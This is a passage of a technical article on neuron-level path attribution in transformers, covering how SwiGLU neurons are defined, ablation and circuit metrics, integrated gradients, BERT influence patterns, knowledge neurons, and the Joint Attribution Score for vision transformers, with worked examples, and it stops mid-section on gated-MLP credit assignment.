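# Neuron-Level Path Attribution in Transformers Beyond Image Models

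## Neurons, circuits and attribution in a transformer

Neuron-level path attribution is a method for finding which individual hidden units, or neurons, inside a transformer carry a computation from the input to a particular output. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models, and they are also used to classify images, recognise speech, control robots and model proteins. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. A path consists of neurons chosen layer by layer, with scores that estimate how much they contribute to the output.

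Neuron-level path attribution belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs by examining its internal workings. Researchers introduced the phrase "neuron path" in 2025 for transformers that classify images, and left attention, other tasks and generative models to future work. Related methods for language models had developed separately under the name "circuit analysis", and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

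### One token through one layer

A language model cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Take the input "The parents", which a model should continue with "are" and not "is". The vector for "parents" travels up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole architecture in terms of this running sum, the residual stream. At one token position, layer $i$ does this:

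$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what the attention block adds and $m$ is what the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) adds. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a unit in layer 3 can affect layer 20 without going through the layers between.

Each attention block has several heads, which move information from one token position to another. At the position of "parents", a head compares the query vector there with the key vector at every position up to that point, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions and writes the result into the residual stream at "parents".

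The MLP works on each position by itself. Most current language models use a gated MLP, and according to *Prox* (2026) the most widely adopted kind is SwiGLU, found in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. It takes a normalised copy $x$ of the residual vector and applies three matrices:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot (x W_{\text{up}}), \qquad m = h\, W_{\text{down}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU multiplies a number by its logistic sigmoid, a factor between 0 and 1, so large positive numbers pass almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink to nearly zero. The vector $h$ usually has several times as many entries as $x$, and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ maps it back to the width of the residual stream.

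After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "parents" into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If we treat the last normalisation as a fixed scaling, the logit for "are" is exactly the sum of the direct contributions from every head, every MLP and the original token vector for "parents", which the residual stream carries to the last layer.

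### Which number is the neuron

The neuron is one entry of $h$: the value after the nonlinearity and the gating, and before the down-projection. For entry $j$,

$$h_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot u_j)$$

where $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the neuron's gate and input weights. The neuron then adds $h_j d_j$ to the residual stream, with $d_j$ the $j$-th row of $W_{\text{down}}$. Suppose the gate product is 2.0 and the input product is 1.5. SiLU(2.0) is about 1.76, the neuron's activation is 2.64, and the model adds 2.64 copies of $d_j$ to the stream. If the gate product were −4.0, the activation would be about −0.11 and the neuron would write almost nothing.

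*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applies this definition to models that take images and text, and *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies it to protein models. Under this definition, the five language models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, with roughly two to four billion parameters each, have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

The MLP's output $m$ is also a list of numbers, and some papers call those numbers neurons. They are a different kind of thing, because nothing in the architecture makes any one coordinate of $m$ special. We can rotate the whole residual stream by multiplying every matrix that writes to it by a rotation $O$ and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse $O^{-1}$. The two cancel, as Ferrando and colleagues show for a purely linear network, where $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2 = xW_1W_2$. (In a transformer, we first have to fold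 the normalisation layers' scale factors into the neighbouring matrices.) The model computes exactly what it did before, but each coordinate of $m$ is now a mixture of all the old coordinates.

The same trick fails on $h$ because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU, a simpler nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reserves the word "neuron" for them.

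The choice has large practical effects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for any coordinate direction, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two conventions on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Accounting for the model's behaviour took about a hundredth as many entries of $h$ as entries of $m$. Arora, Wu and colleagues suspect the privileged basis is the reason.

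Residual-stream coordinates are slightly less arbitrary than the algebra suggests. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched single coordinates between separately trained models and found an average correlation of 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the correlation was higher with the original axes in all twelve model pairs. A privileged basis, though, does not guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, so a path can be causally right and still hard to interpret.

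The size of a neuron's activation also means little on its own. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a symmetry of the SwiGLU MLP. Multiplying a neuron's input weights $u_j$ by a constant and dividing its output weights $d_j$ by the same constant multiplies the activation by that constant but leaves the model's outputs identical. The gradient with respect to the activation is divided by the same constant, so a score that multiplies activation by gradient stays the same, but a ranking by activation alone can change.

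### Targets and ablations

Attribution explains a single number, called the target. For the input "The parents", a common target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. For an image classifier, the target could be the probability of one class.

The basic experiment is ablation, which overwrites a unit's activation while the model runs and measures how far the target moves. The experimenter chooses the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on "The parents", 1.6 on average over a dataset, and 1.0 on "The parent". Zero ablation sets it to 0, and mean ablation sets it to 1.6. Counterfactual ablation, also known as activation patching, sets it to 1.0, its value on "The parent". This is the counterfactual input, a minimally changed input that calls for a different answer, here "is". Since the two inputs differ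 only in grammatical number, counterfactual ablation isolates the neuron's contribution to agreement.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) objected to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later units may rely on the average output of a neuron or head as a constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the task. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They replaced outputs with their averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but lose the information about who is who. Zero ablation is still used. Li and Subramani used it for their main experiments, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

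Ablating units one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several are ablated together. When Wang and colleagues ablated each of GPT-2 small's MLPs separately, the model still did the task well unless the ablated MLP was the first layer's. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer together, the model could no longer do the task. They also found backup attention heads that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are ablated.

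### Circuits and how to grade them

A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines its nodes as components or other units and its edges as the flow of information between them. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, since a neuron may have one function at the token "parents" and another at the end of the sentence.

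Researchers grade a circuit by two ablations. Write $m(M)$ for the average target in the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ for its value when every node is ablated, $m(C)$ for its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and $m(\bar{C})$ for its value when the circuit itself is ablated and the rest left intact. (This $m$ is the target, unrelated to the MLP output above.) In the normalised form that Marks and colleagues use,

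$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0, it falls to 0.5 with everything ablated, and the circuit alone gives 3.3. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. If ablating just the circuit leaves a logit difference of 0.85, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Faithfulness alone can't detect a backup elsewhere in the model that does the same job as the circuit. With such a backup, the circuit may still reproduce the behaviour on its own, but ablating it leaves the behaviour largely in place, so the completeness score is high.

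Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name, so a circuit that omits them may produce a larger logit difference than the whole model does.

These standardised formulas came later. Wang and colleagues simply reported the gap between the circuit and the full model, which was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Their definition of completeness was stricter. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) describes it as requiring that, for every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the full model leave the same performance. The circuit they found has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, which is too many to check. Ablating the whole circuit once is a substitute that takes far less computation.

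Both scores depend on how the experimenter ablates, so readers can't interpret a faithfulness of 0.8 without knowing the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the GPT-2 circuit and others, changing details such as whether the ablation removes nodes or edges, and found the scores highly sensitive to those choices.

### Integrated gradients

Testing every neuron by ablation requires a separate run of the model for each one, which is impractical with 300,000 neurons. Gradients require far less compute because one backward pass gives the slope of the target with respect to every neuron. Multiplying a neuron's slope by the change in its activation estimates the effect of ablating it, but this estimate can be misleading because it uses the slope at a single point.

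Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. They designed it to score a network's inputs, such as pixels, and later researchers carried it over to internal units. For a neuron whose activation is $v$ on the actual input and $v'$ on the baseline,

$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = (v - v') \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v' + \alpha (v - v')} d\alpha$$

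The attribution is the average slope of the target as the activation moves from its baseline value to its actual value, multiplied by the difference between the two values.

The one-variable example from the integrated-gradients paper can be applied to a single neuron. The target is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - v)$, where $v$ is the neuron's activation. It rises with slope 1 until $v$ reaches 1 and is flat afterwards. The baseline activation is 0 and the actual activation is 2, so the target goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at $v = 2$ is zero, so a score based on it is also zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. The integrated-gradients score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the target.

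In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a few points. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.2 to 2.0, only four fall on the rising part (the kink at 1.0 counts as flat), so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. Arora and colleagues use ten backward passes per example, so this kind of error could affect their scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the actual input and on the baseline. They called this property completeness, but we call it conservation here to avoid confusion with the completeness of a circuit. The proof covers inputs that move together from the baseline. Several versions of the method now exist for internal neurons, and Arora and colleagues note that these need not satisfy the original axioms.

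### From scores to paths

Scoring neurons individually does not identify a path. A high-scoring neuron in layer 5 and another in layer 20 may form a chain or affect the output by separate routes, and their scores do not show which. Some neurons also matter only in combination. Identifying a path therefore requires either a joint score for a whole set of neurons, as in the 2025 method for image classifiers, or weights on the connections between them.

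Any method that builds such a path, in whatever kind of model, has to answer four questions.

1. **Which units are the nodes?** They may be neurons, attention heads or whole MLP blocks. They may also be features from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP with a larger set of units, few of them active at once.
2. **What is the target?** A classifier offers an obvious one. A language model produces a fresh set of logits at every step, and Barez and colleagues observe that most circuit-discovery methods explain a single generated token.
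3. **What is the baseline input?** A counterfactual such as "The parent" works well when one exists. For ordinary text there is often no natural counterpart, and Arora and colleagues then measure each neuron against an activation of zero.
4. **Which nonlinear steps are held fixed?** Integrated gradients holds none of them fixed. Relevance patching (RelP) freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and the sigmoid factor inside SiLU at their values on the actual input. That makes the remaining computation much easier to divide among neurons, but with the attention weights frozen, a neuron gets no credit for changing where a head looks.

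## Paths with one neuron per layer

The simplest kind of path takes one unit from each layer. The 2025 neuron path method finds such paths in image classifiers. It builds on two earlier studies of BERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides. One study traced chains of units through BERT's layers, but those units were much larger than neurons. The other scored individual neurons but did not determine how they connect.

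### Influence patterns in BERT

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, started from the chain rule. Suppose an input $s$ affects a target $t$ through two intermediate units, $a$ and $b$. The slope from $s$ to $a$ is 0.5 and the slope from $a$ to $t$ is 4, so the route through $a$ contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2. The slopes along the route through $b$ are 3 and −0.5, so it contributes −1.5. The total slope of $t$ with respect to $s$ is the sum over routes, 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so a single route can have more influence than all the routes combined.

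In BERT, the nodes are the residual-stream vectors at each token position and layer. A finer version of the graph adds the attention heads, and also the skip connections that carry a vector past an attention block unchanged. An influence pattern $\pi$ is a sequence of such nodes, and its influence is

$$I(x,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\prod_{i} \frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)}\right]$$

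Here $z$ ranges evenly over the straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, as in integrated gradients. The baseline is the vector BERT uses for a masked word. Most nodes are vectors, so the derivatives between them are matrices. Adjacent nodes in a pattern can be several layers apart, and the derivative between them then includes every path connecting them.

This makes a greedy search possible. The search starts with a pattern that contains only an input word and the target, which covers every route between them. It tries each token position in the first layer, keeps the one that gives the highest influence, and repeats this for each later layer. Once every layer has a position, a second pass chooses either one attention head or the skip connection between each pair of positions in adjacent layers.

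Lu and colleagues mostly used a six-layer BERT with eight heads per layer. In a typical task, the model had to choose "is" or "are" for the gap in "the author that the guard likes ___ young". Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the finer patterns, about three times the share of attention heads, although each layer has many heads and only one skip connection. In two sentences that Lu and colleagues plotted, the influence of the subject noun stayed at the noun's own position until the last layer, where one head moved it to the gap. When they replaced each skip connection in the patterns with all the heads of that layer, accuracy fell to roughly chance.

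Another experiment kept only the position-level patterns in BERT and set everything else to zero. Accuracy was between 96% and 100% on seven tasks. This doesn't show that the patterns reproduce what BERT normally does, because the experiment kept only the patterns of words that pushed BERT towards the right answer and removed the misleading words. On one task, choosing between "himself" and "herself", the ablated model scored 99% and the intact one 73%.

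Lu and colleagues acknowledged that a greedy search can miss the best pattern and that information may spread over several nodes in a layer. Still, in one task, the patterns their search found beat 999.96 out of 1,000 random patterns on average. For neuron-level work, the larger problem is the size of the nodes. A residual vector in BERT has hundreds of coordinates, so a pattern of such vectors shows where information travels but not which neurons handle it.

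### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons with which BERT recalls a fact. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and took the probability of the right answer, "Dublin", as the target. Each neuron's score is its integrated gradient at the masked position, from a baseline of zero. They approximated the integral with 20 steps and discarded every neuron that scored below a fifth of the maximum. Since some of the remaining neurons might respond to the wording rather than the fact, they kept only those that recurred across most of a set of differently worded prompts.

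This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. That average is partly a product of the design, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the recurrence threshold until it fell between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone lowered the probability by only 1.47%. Two facts of different kinds shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average.

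Many later studies of language models also score neurons, select the top few and intervene on them. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) lists applications of this method to bias, culture and individual languages. But the method identifies a set of neurons, not a path. Dai and colleagues named the interactions between knowledge neurons as an open question.

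### The joint attribution score

The term "neuron path" comes from *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025). This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who traced GPT-2's name-completion circuit. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues first applied the knowledge-neuron score to two vision transformers with nearly identical architectures. ViT-B-16 had learned from labelled images, while MAE-B-16 had first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The high-scoring neurons had almost opposite distributions over the layers in the two models.

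They took this as a sign that individual scores miss something. They reasoned that every layer should contain at least one important neuron, because vision models are known to build up from simple patterns to whole objects as depth increases. Based on this assumption, they defined a neuron path as the combination of exactly one neuron per layer that maximises a chosen score.

Their own choice is the Joint Attribution Score (JAS). Let $F$ be the probability of the image's true class as a function of the path neurons' activations. For a path with $N$ neurons,

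$$\mathrm{JAS}(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar w_n\int_0^1\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\bar w_n$ is the actual activation of the path's neuron in layer $n$, and the activations of all the neurons in the path increase together from zero to their actual values. Wang and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps, as Dai and colleagues had. For a single neuron, JAS is the same as the knowledge-neuron score.

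The search builds the path from the bottom up:

1. Start at the first layer with an empty path.
2. For every neuron in the layer, compute the JAS of the path so far plus that neuron.
3. Add the neuron with the highest result to the path.
4. Go to the next layer and repeat until the last.

The search never revises an earlier choice. ViT-B-16 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so there are about $7 \times 10^{41}$ possible paths. The search scores 36,864 of them, one for each neuron in the model.

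### What the image experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested four models on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. They found a path for every image, set its neurons to zero, and measured the change in accuracy. For comparison, they also built paths by choosing the most active neuron in each layer, and by using a version of influence patterns that they adapted to single neurons. The last three columns below give the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

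| Model | JAS of the neuron path | Neuron path removed | Influence pattern removed | Most active neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 0.4078 | −2.40 | −0.50 | +0.07 |
| ViT-B-32 | 0.6610 | −3.81 | −1.24 | −0.15 |
| ViT-L-32 | 1.0086 | −5.28 | −1.41 | +0.16 |
| MAE-B-16 | 0.0095 | −26.50 | −15.67 | −2.80 |

On ViT-B-16, the influence-pattern path had a JAS of 0.0412, a tenth of the neuron path's, but the comparison means little because only the neuron-path search was designed to maximise JAS. Removing the paths is a fairer test, and removing the neuron path did the most damage in all four models. Doubling the neuron path's activations raised accuracy by 2.04 points on ViT-B-16, but this isn't a way to improve a classifier because the search used each image's true class to find the path.

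Wang and colleagues did not report results for taking the top knowledge neuron in each layer, scored individually. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from scoring neurons jointly and how much from using integrated gradients on neurons at all.

JAS is also a poor guide to importance across models. The paths in MAE-B-16 have about a hundredth of the JAS of those in ViT-L-32, yet removing them lowers accuracy by five times as much.

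To study whole classes, Wang and colleagues counted how often each neuron appeared in the paths of a class's 50 images. At most layers of ViT-B-16, a few neurons appeared much more often than the rest. They compared these counts between classes using cosine similarity. As visual evidence, they displayed the nearest and farthest neighbours of a few randomly chosen classes. In these examples, the classes with the most similar counts also tend to be similar in meaning.

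In the pruning experiment, they used 40 images per class to find the neurons that appeared most often in each layer, then set some or all of the other MLP neurons to zero and classified the remaining 10 images. Accuracy was highest when they kept five neurons per layer and fell when they kept more. They concluded that most neurons in these models are redundant.

An appendix table weakens the case for JAS. When five neurons were kept per layer and all others were set to zero, 12-layer paths gave an accuracy of 0.541 with neurons chosen by JAS and 0.532 with neurons chosen by activation alone. Six-layer paths gave 0.521 and 0.518. The activation rule had almost no effect in the removal test on the ViT models, so the two tests seem to measure different things. The set of surviving neurons also depends on the true class of the test image, whereas an ordinary pruned classifier would have to use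 one set for every image, so the choice of neurons itself gives the network information about the answer.

### What the score adds up to

As printed, JAS lacks the conservation property of integrated gradients, so it may not equal the change in the output. The formula multiplies the sum of all the activations by the integrated sum of all the gradients, so each neuron's activation multiplies the other neurons' gradients as well as its own.

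For $F = 2a - b$, moving both neurons from zero to $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ changes $F$ from 0 to −1. Ordinary integrated gradients gives $a$ a score of 1 × 2 = 2 and $b$ a score of 3 × (−1) = −3, for a total of −1. JAS is (1 + 3) × (2 − 1) = 4, which has the wrong sign and the wrong size. The extra 5 comes from the cross terms, 1 × (−1) and 3 × 2, which multiply one neuron's activation by the other's slope.

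The reported results are consistent with this. $F$ is a probability, so it can't change by more than 1, but the average JAS on ViT-L-32 is 1.0086.

The cross terms not only stop the scores from adding up but can also distort the ranking of neurons. Suppose the path so far contains one neuron with activation 1 and slope 2. Candidate $b$ has activation 3 and slope 0, so it has no effect on the output. Candidate $c$ has activation 1 and slope 1.5. Adding $b$ gives (1 + 3) × (2 + 0) = 8, and adding $c$ gives (1 + 1) × (2 + 1.5) = 7, so the search would pick $b$. The removal results suggest that this doesn't ruin the paths in practice, at least for these image models, but it is a reason to test a path by ablation rather than rely on its JAS.

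JAS also evaluates $F$ with every path neuron set to an assigned value. Its gradients therefore leave out any influence that one path neuron has through the next, which is the main thing one would want a path to capture. Suppose neuron $b$ in layer 2 copies neuron $a$ in layer 1, and the target equals $b$. The product of slopes along the chain is 1 × 1 = 1, so an influence pattern would register the influence of $a$. In JAS, changing $a$ while $b$ stays at its assigned value has no effect on the target, so the gradient for $a$ is zero.

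Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, returned to products of slopes and obtained a score that does add up. With $A^l_{i_l}$ the activation of the path's unit in layer $l$, the path's contribution is

$$C = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\,\frac{\partial A^0_{i_0}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

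where $\alpha$ moves the input from its baseline to its actual value. The contributions of all paths sum to the change in the output, and those of the paths through one neuron sum to that neuron's own contribution. Liu and colleagues note that the definition is equivalent to one that Lu's group had published in 2020 for an older type of language model.

They also replaced the greedy search with one that is guaranteed to find the strongest paths. It computes an upper bound on the contribution of any path that completes a given partial path, and always extends the partial path with the highest bound. Once a finished path's contribution exceeds every remaining bound, no remaining path can be stronger. The search ran on a laptop for a plain 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer and about $10^{28}$ paths.

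In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a small network that recognises handwritten digits had a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The neuron had 16,384 paths to that score, and their large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. A path with one neuron per layer would be just one of these, so it would not show the cancellation. Liu and colleagues tested their method on small networks, a model of the mouse retina and the attention heads of a vision transformer, but not on language models.

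### Obstacles to using the method on language models

No published work appears to have applied JAS to a language model or to any other model that does not process images. For future work, Wang and colleagues proposed extending JAS from MLP neurons to the whole transformer block, and from classification to tasks such as segmentation and image generation.

Size is the most obvious obstacle. ViT-B-16 has 36,864 neurons and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 (32 layers of 14,336). With 20 integration steps, scoring every candidate separately takes about 737,000 forward and backward passes for ViT-B-16 and 9.2 million for Llama, and each pass through Llama takes far more compute. Wang and colleagues computed the gradients in parallel and put the time for an experiment at 10 to 20 hours. They estimated that the compute grows as $L \cdot m \cdot n \cdot T \cdot d^2$, for $L$ layers, $m$ steps, $n$ neurons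 per layer, $T$ tokens and vectors of width $d$. But $T \cdot d^2$ covers running only one layer. A pass through the whole network takes $L$ times as much compute, which adds another factor of 32 for Llama.

Token positions multiply the number of candidates again. The JAS formula has no index for position, and Dai and colleagues avoided the issue by looking only at the masked word. If we treat each position separately, as Arora and colleagues do, Llama has almost 46 million candidate nodes on a prompt of 100 tokens.

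Even with unlimited computing power, the rule of one neuron per layer would fit language models badly. Lu and colleagues found that much of the influence in BERT bypasses attention blocks, and the residual stream also lets a neuron's output bypass later MLPs. Dai and colleagues found two knowledge neurons for the capital of Ireland, in layers 9 and 10, and four for the fact that Kuwait is in Asia, with one in layer 6, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10. A neuron path for the Kuwait fact would have to drop one of the two in layer 9 and add a neuron in every layer that had none. A path would also be too small for some tasks. In Llama it has 32 neurons, while Arora and colleagues needed around 200 to account almost completely for subject–verb agreement.

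Gated MLPs cause a problem that the image models in these experiments don't have. The rescaling of SwiGLU neurons described in the previous section leaves each neuron's activation times its own gradient unchanged, but JAS also multiplies one neuron's activation by another's gradient. If we rescale $a$ by 10 in the earlier example, $F$ becomes $0.2a - b$ with $a = 10$ and $b = 3$. The output is still −1, but JAS goes from 4 to 13 × (−0.8) = −10.4. Two language models with identical behaviour could therefore have different neuron paths.

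Finally, a neuron path has no edges, because JAS scores a set of neurons and assigns no weight to the link between one layer's neuron and the next. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), a method for vision models, instead builds circuits by testing how strongly neurons depend on one another. The language-model methods in later sections also compute weights for connections.

Most neuron-level studies of language models still score neurons individually. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) applies the knowledge-neuron formula to multi-token answers by summing the tokens' log probabilities. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the formula's integral with a single product of activation and gradient, and keeps each neuron's highest score across token positions.

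## How a neuron's effect on the output is scored

The rules for scoring individual neurons differ in how many passes they need and how they treat the nonlinear parts of the network. In the formulas, $v$ is a neuron's activation on the actual input, $v'$ is its baseline value and $m$ is the target.

### Ablating one neuron at a time

The most direct score is the fall in the target when the neuron takes its baseline value and everything after it is recomputed:

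$$\text{effect}(v) = m(v) - m(v')$$

Researchers judge faster methods against this one. It is exact for a single neuron, but each neuron needs its own forward pass. At 50 passes a second, scoring all the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on one prompt would take about two and a half hours.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda introduced, is the gradient estimate from the first section, a neuron's slope times the change in its activation:

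$$\text{AtP}(v) = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The slope is computed at the actual input. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 on "The parents" and 1.0 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.2, the estimated effect is (3.0 − 1.0) × 0.2 = 0.4. Scoring the whole model takes two forward passes (one for each input) and one backward pass.

The estimate can be very poor. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared it with real patching on 100 name-completion prompts like the "Mary and John" sentence. For the outputs of whole MLP blocks, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.910 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.195 in GPT-2 small and 0.006 in GPT-2 large. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, it was 0.979. The estimate may be better for a single neuron, which changes the residual stream much less than a whole block does.

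### The second-order correction

The linear estimate fails when the slope changes between $v$ and $v'$. Suppose the target is $v^2$ and the activation drops from 3 to 1. The target falls by 9 − 1 = 8, but the slope at 3 is 6, so attribution patching estimates a fall of 2 × 6 = 12.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\text{effect}(v) \approx (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v} - \frac{1}{2}(v - v')^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial v^2}$$

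In the example, the second derivative is 2, the correction is 4 and the result is exactly 8. An attention head's output is a vector, so a matrix of second derivatives replaces the single second derivative. A second backward pass computes the correction without building the matrix.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the target through the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature from the neuron's own nonlinearity, and almost uncorrelated with it. The local curvature is easy to calculate, but correcting with it alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

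For large changes, even the second-order estimate can overshoot. A multi-step version divides the change into several smaller ones and corrects each. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
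|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

The correction helps a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on the factual ones. Its benefit also depends on where one reads the neuron. The one-step correction reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons read before the nonlinearity, but by only 2–7% for neurons read after it, which is the definition used here. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the target being nearly linear in those activations. But a small percentage reduction doesn't show whether the error was small to begin with or the correction missed it.

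A large correction relative to the first estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. The ratio of the two, called the reliability score, is 4/12 = 0.33 in the $v^2$ example. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

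Each corrected component needs its own forward pass and two backward passes, whereas exact patching needs just one forward pass. It therefore seems simpler to patch the flagged components and get their real effect. Zhang and Wang also describe a newer method that makes a few exact measurements and uses them to correct the other estimates.

### Integrated gradients on activations

Integrated gradients averages the slope between the baseline and the actual value. Arora, Wu and colleagues distinguish three versions for hidden neurons:

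- **IG-activations** moves the neuron's own activation from $v'$ to $v$, as if it were an input to the network.
- **IG-inputs** moves the model's input instead, averages the neuron's slope along the way and multiplies by the total change $v - v'$.
- **Conductance** also moves the input, but multiplies each slope by the amount the neuron changed at that step.

IG-inputs and conductance can give very different scores. Suppose a neuron stays at 0 for nine of ten steps and jumps to 2 at the tenth. The target's slope with respect to the neuron is 1 for the first nine steps and 0.1 at the tenth. IG-inputs gives 2 × 0.91 = 1.82. Conductance gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, because the neuron changed only when the slope was small. Arora, Wu and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled of the three methods, but recent benchmarks do not use it.

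The number of backward passes depends on whether the neurons move along the path together or one at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues used ten backward passes in their experiments, which can cover hundreds of thousands of neurons only if many of them move at once. Moving each component separately takes ten passes per component. Zhang and Wang estimated about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 8B has 448 times as many neurons as attention heads, so at the same rate its neurons would take about 30 GPU-years per task.

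### Dividing credit at a product

Gated MLPs multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, and the scoring rules differ in how they divide the credit between them. For example, if $F = ab$ with $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and a baseline of zero, then $F = 6$.

The slope of $F$ with respect to $a$ is $b = 3$, so gradient times activation scores $a$ at 2 × 3 = 6. The slope with respect to $b$ is $a = 2$, so $b$ also gets 3 × 2 = 6. The two scores add up to 12, twice the value of $F$.

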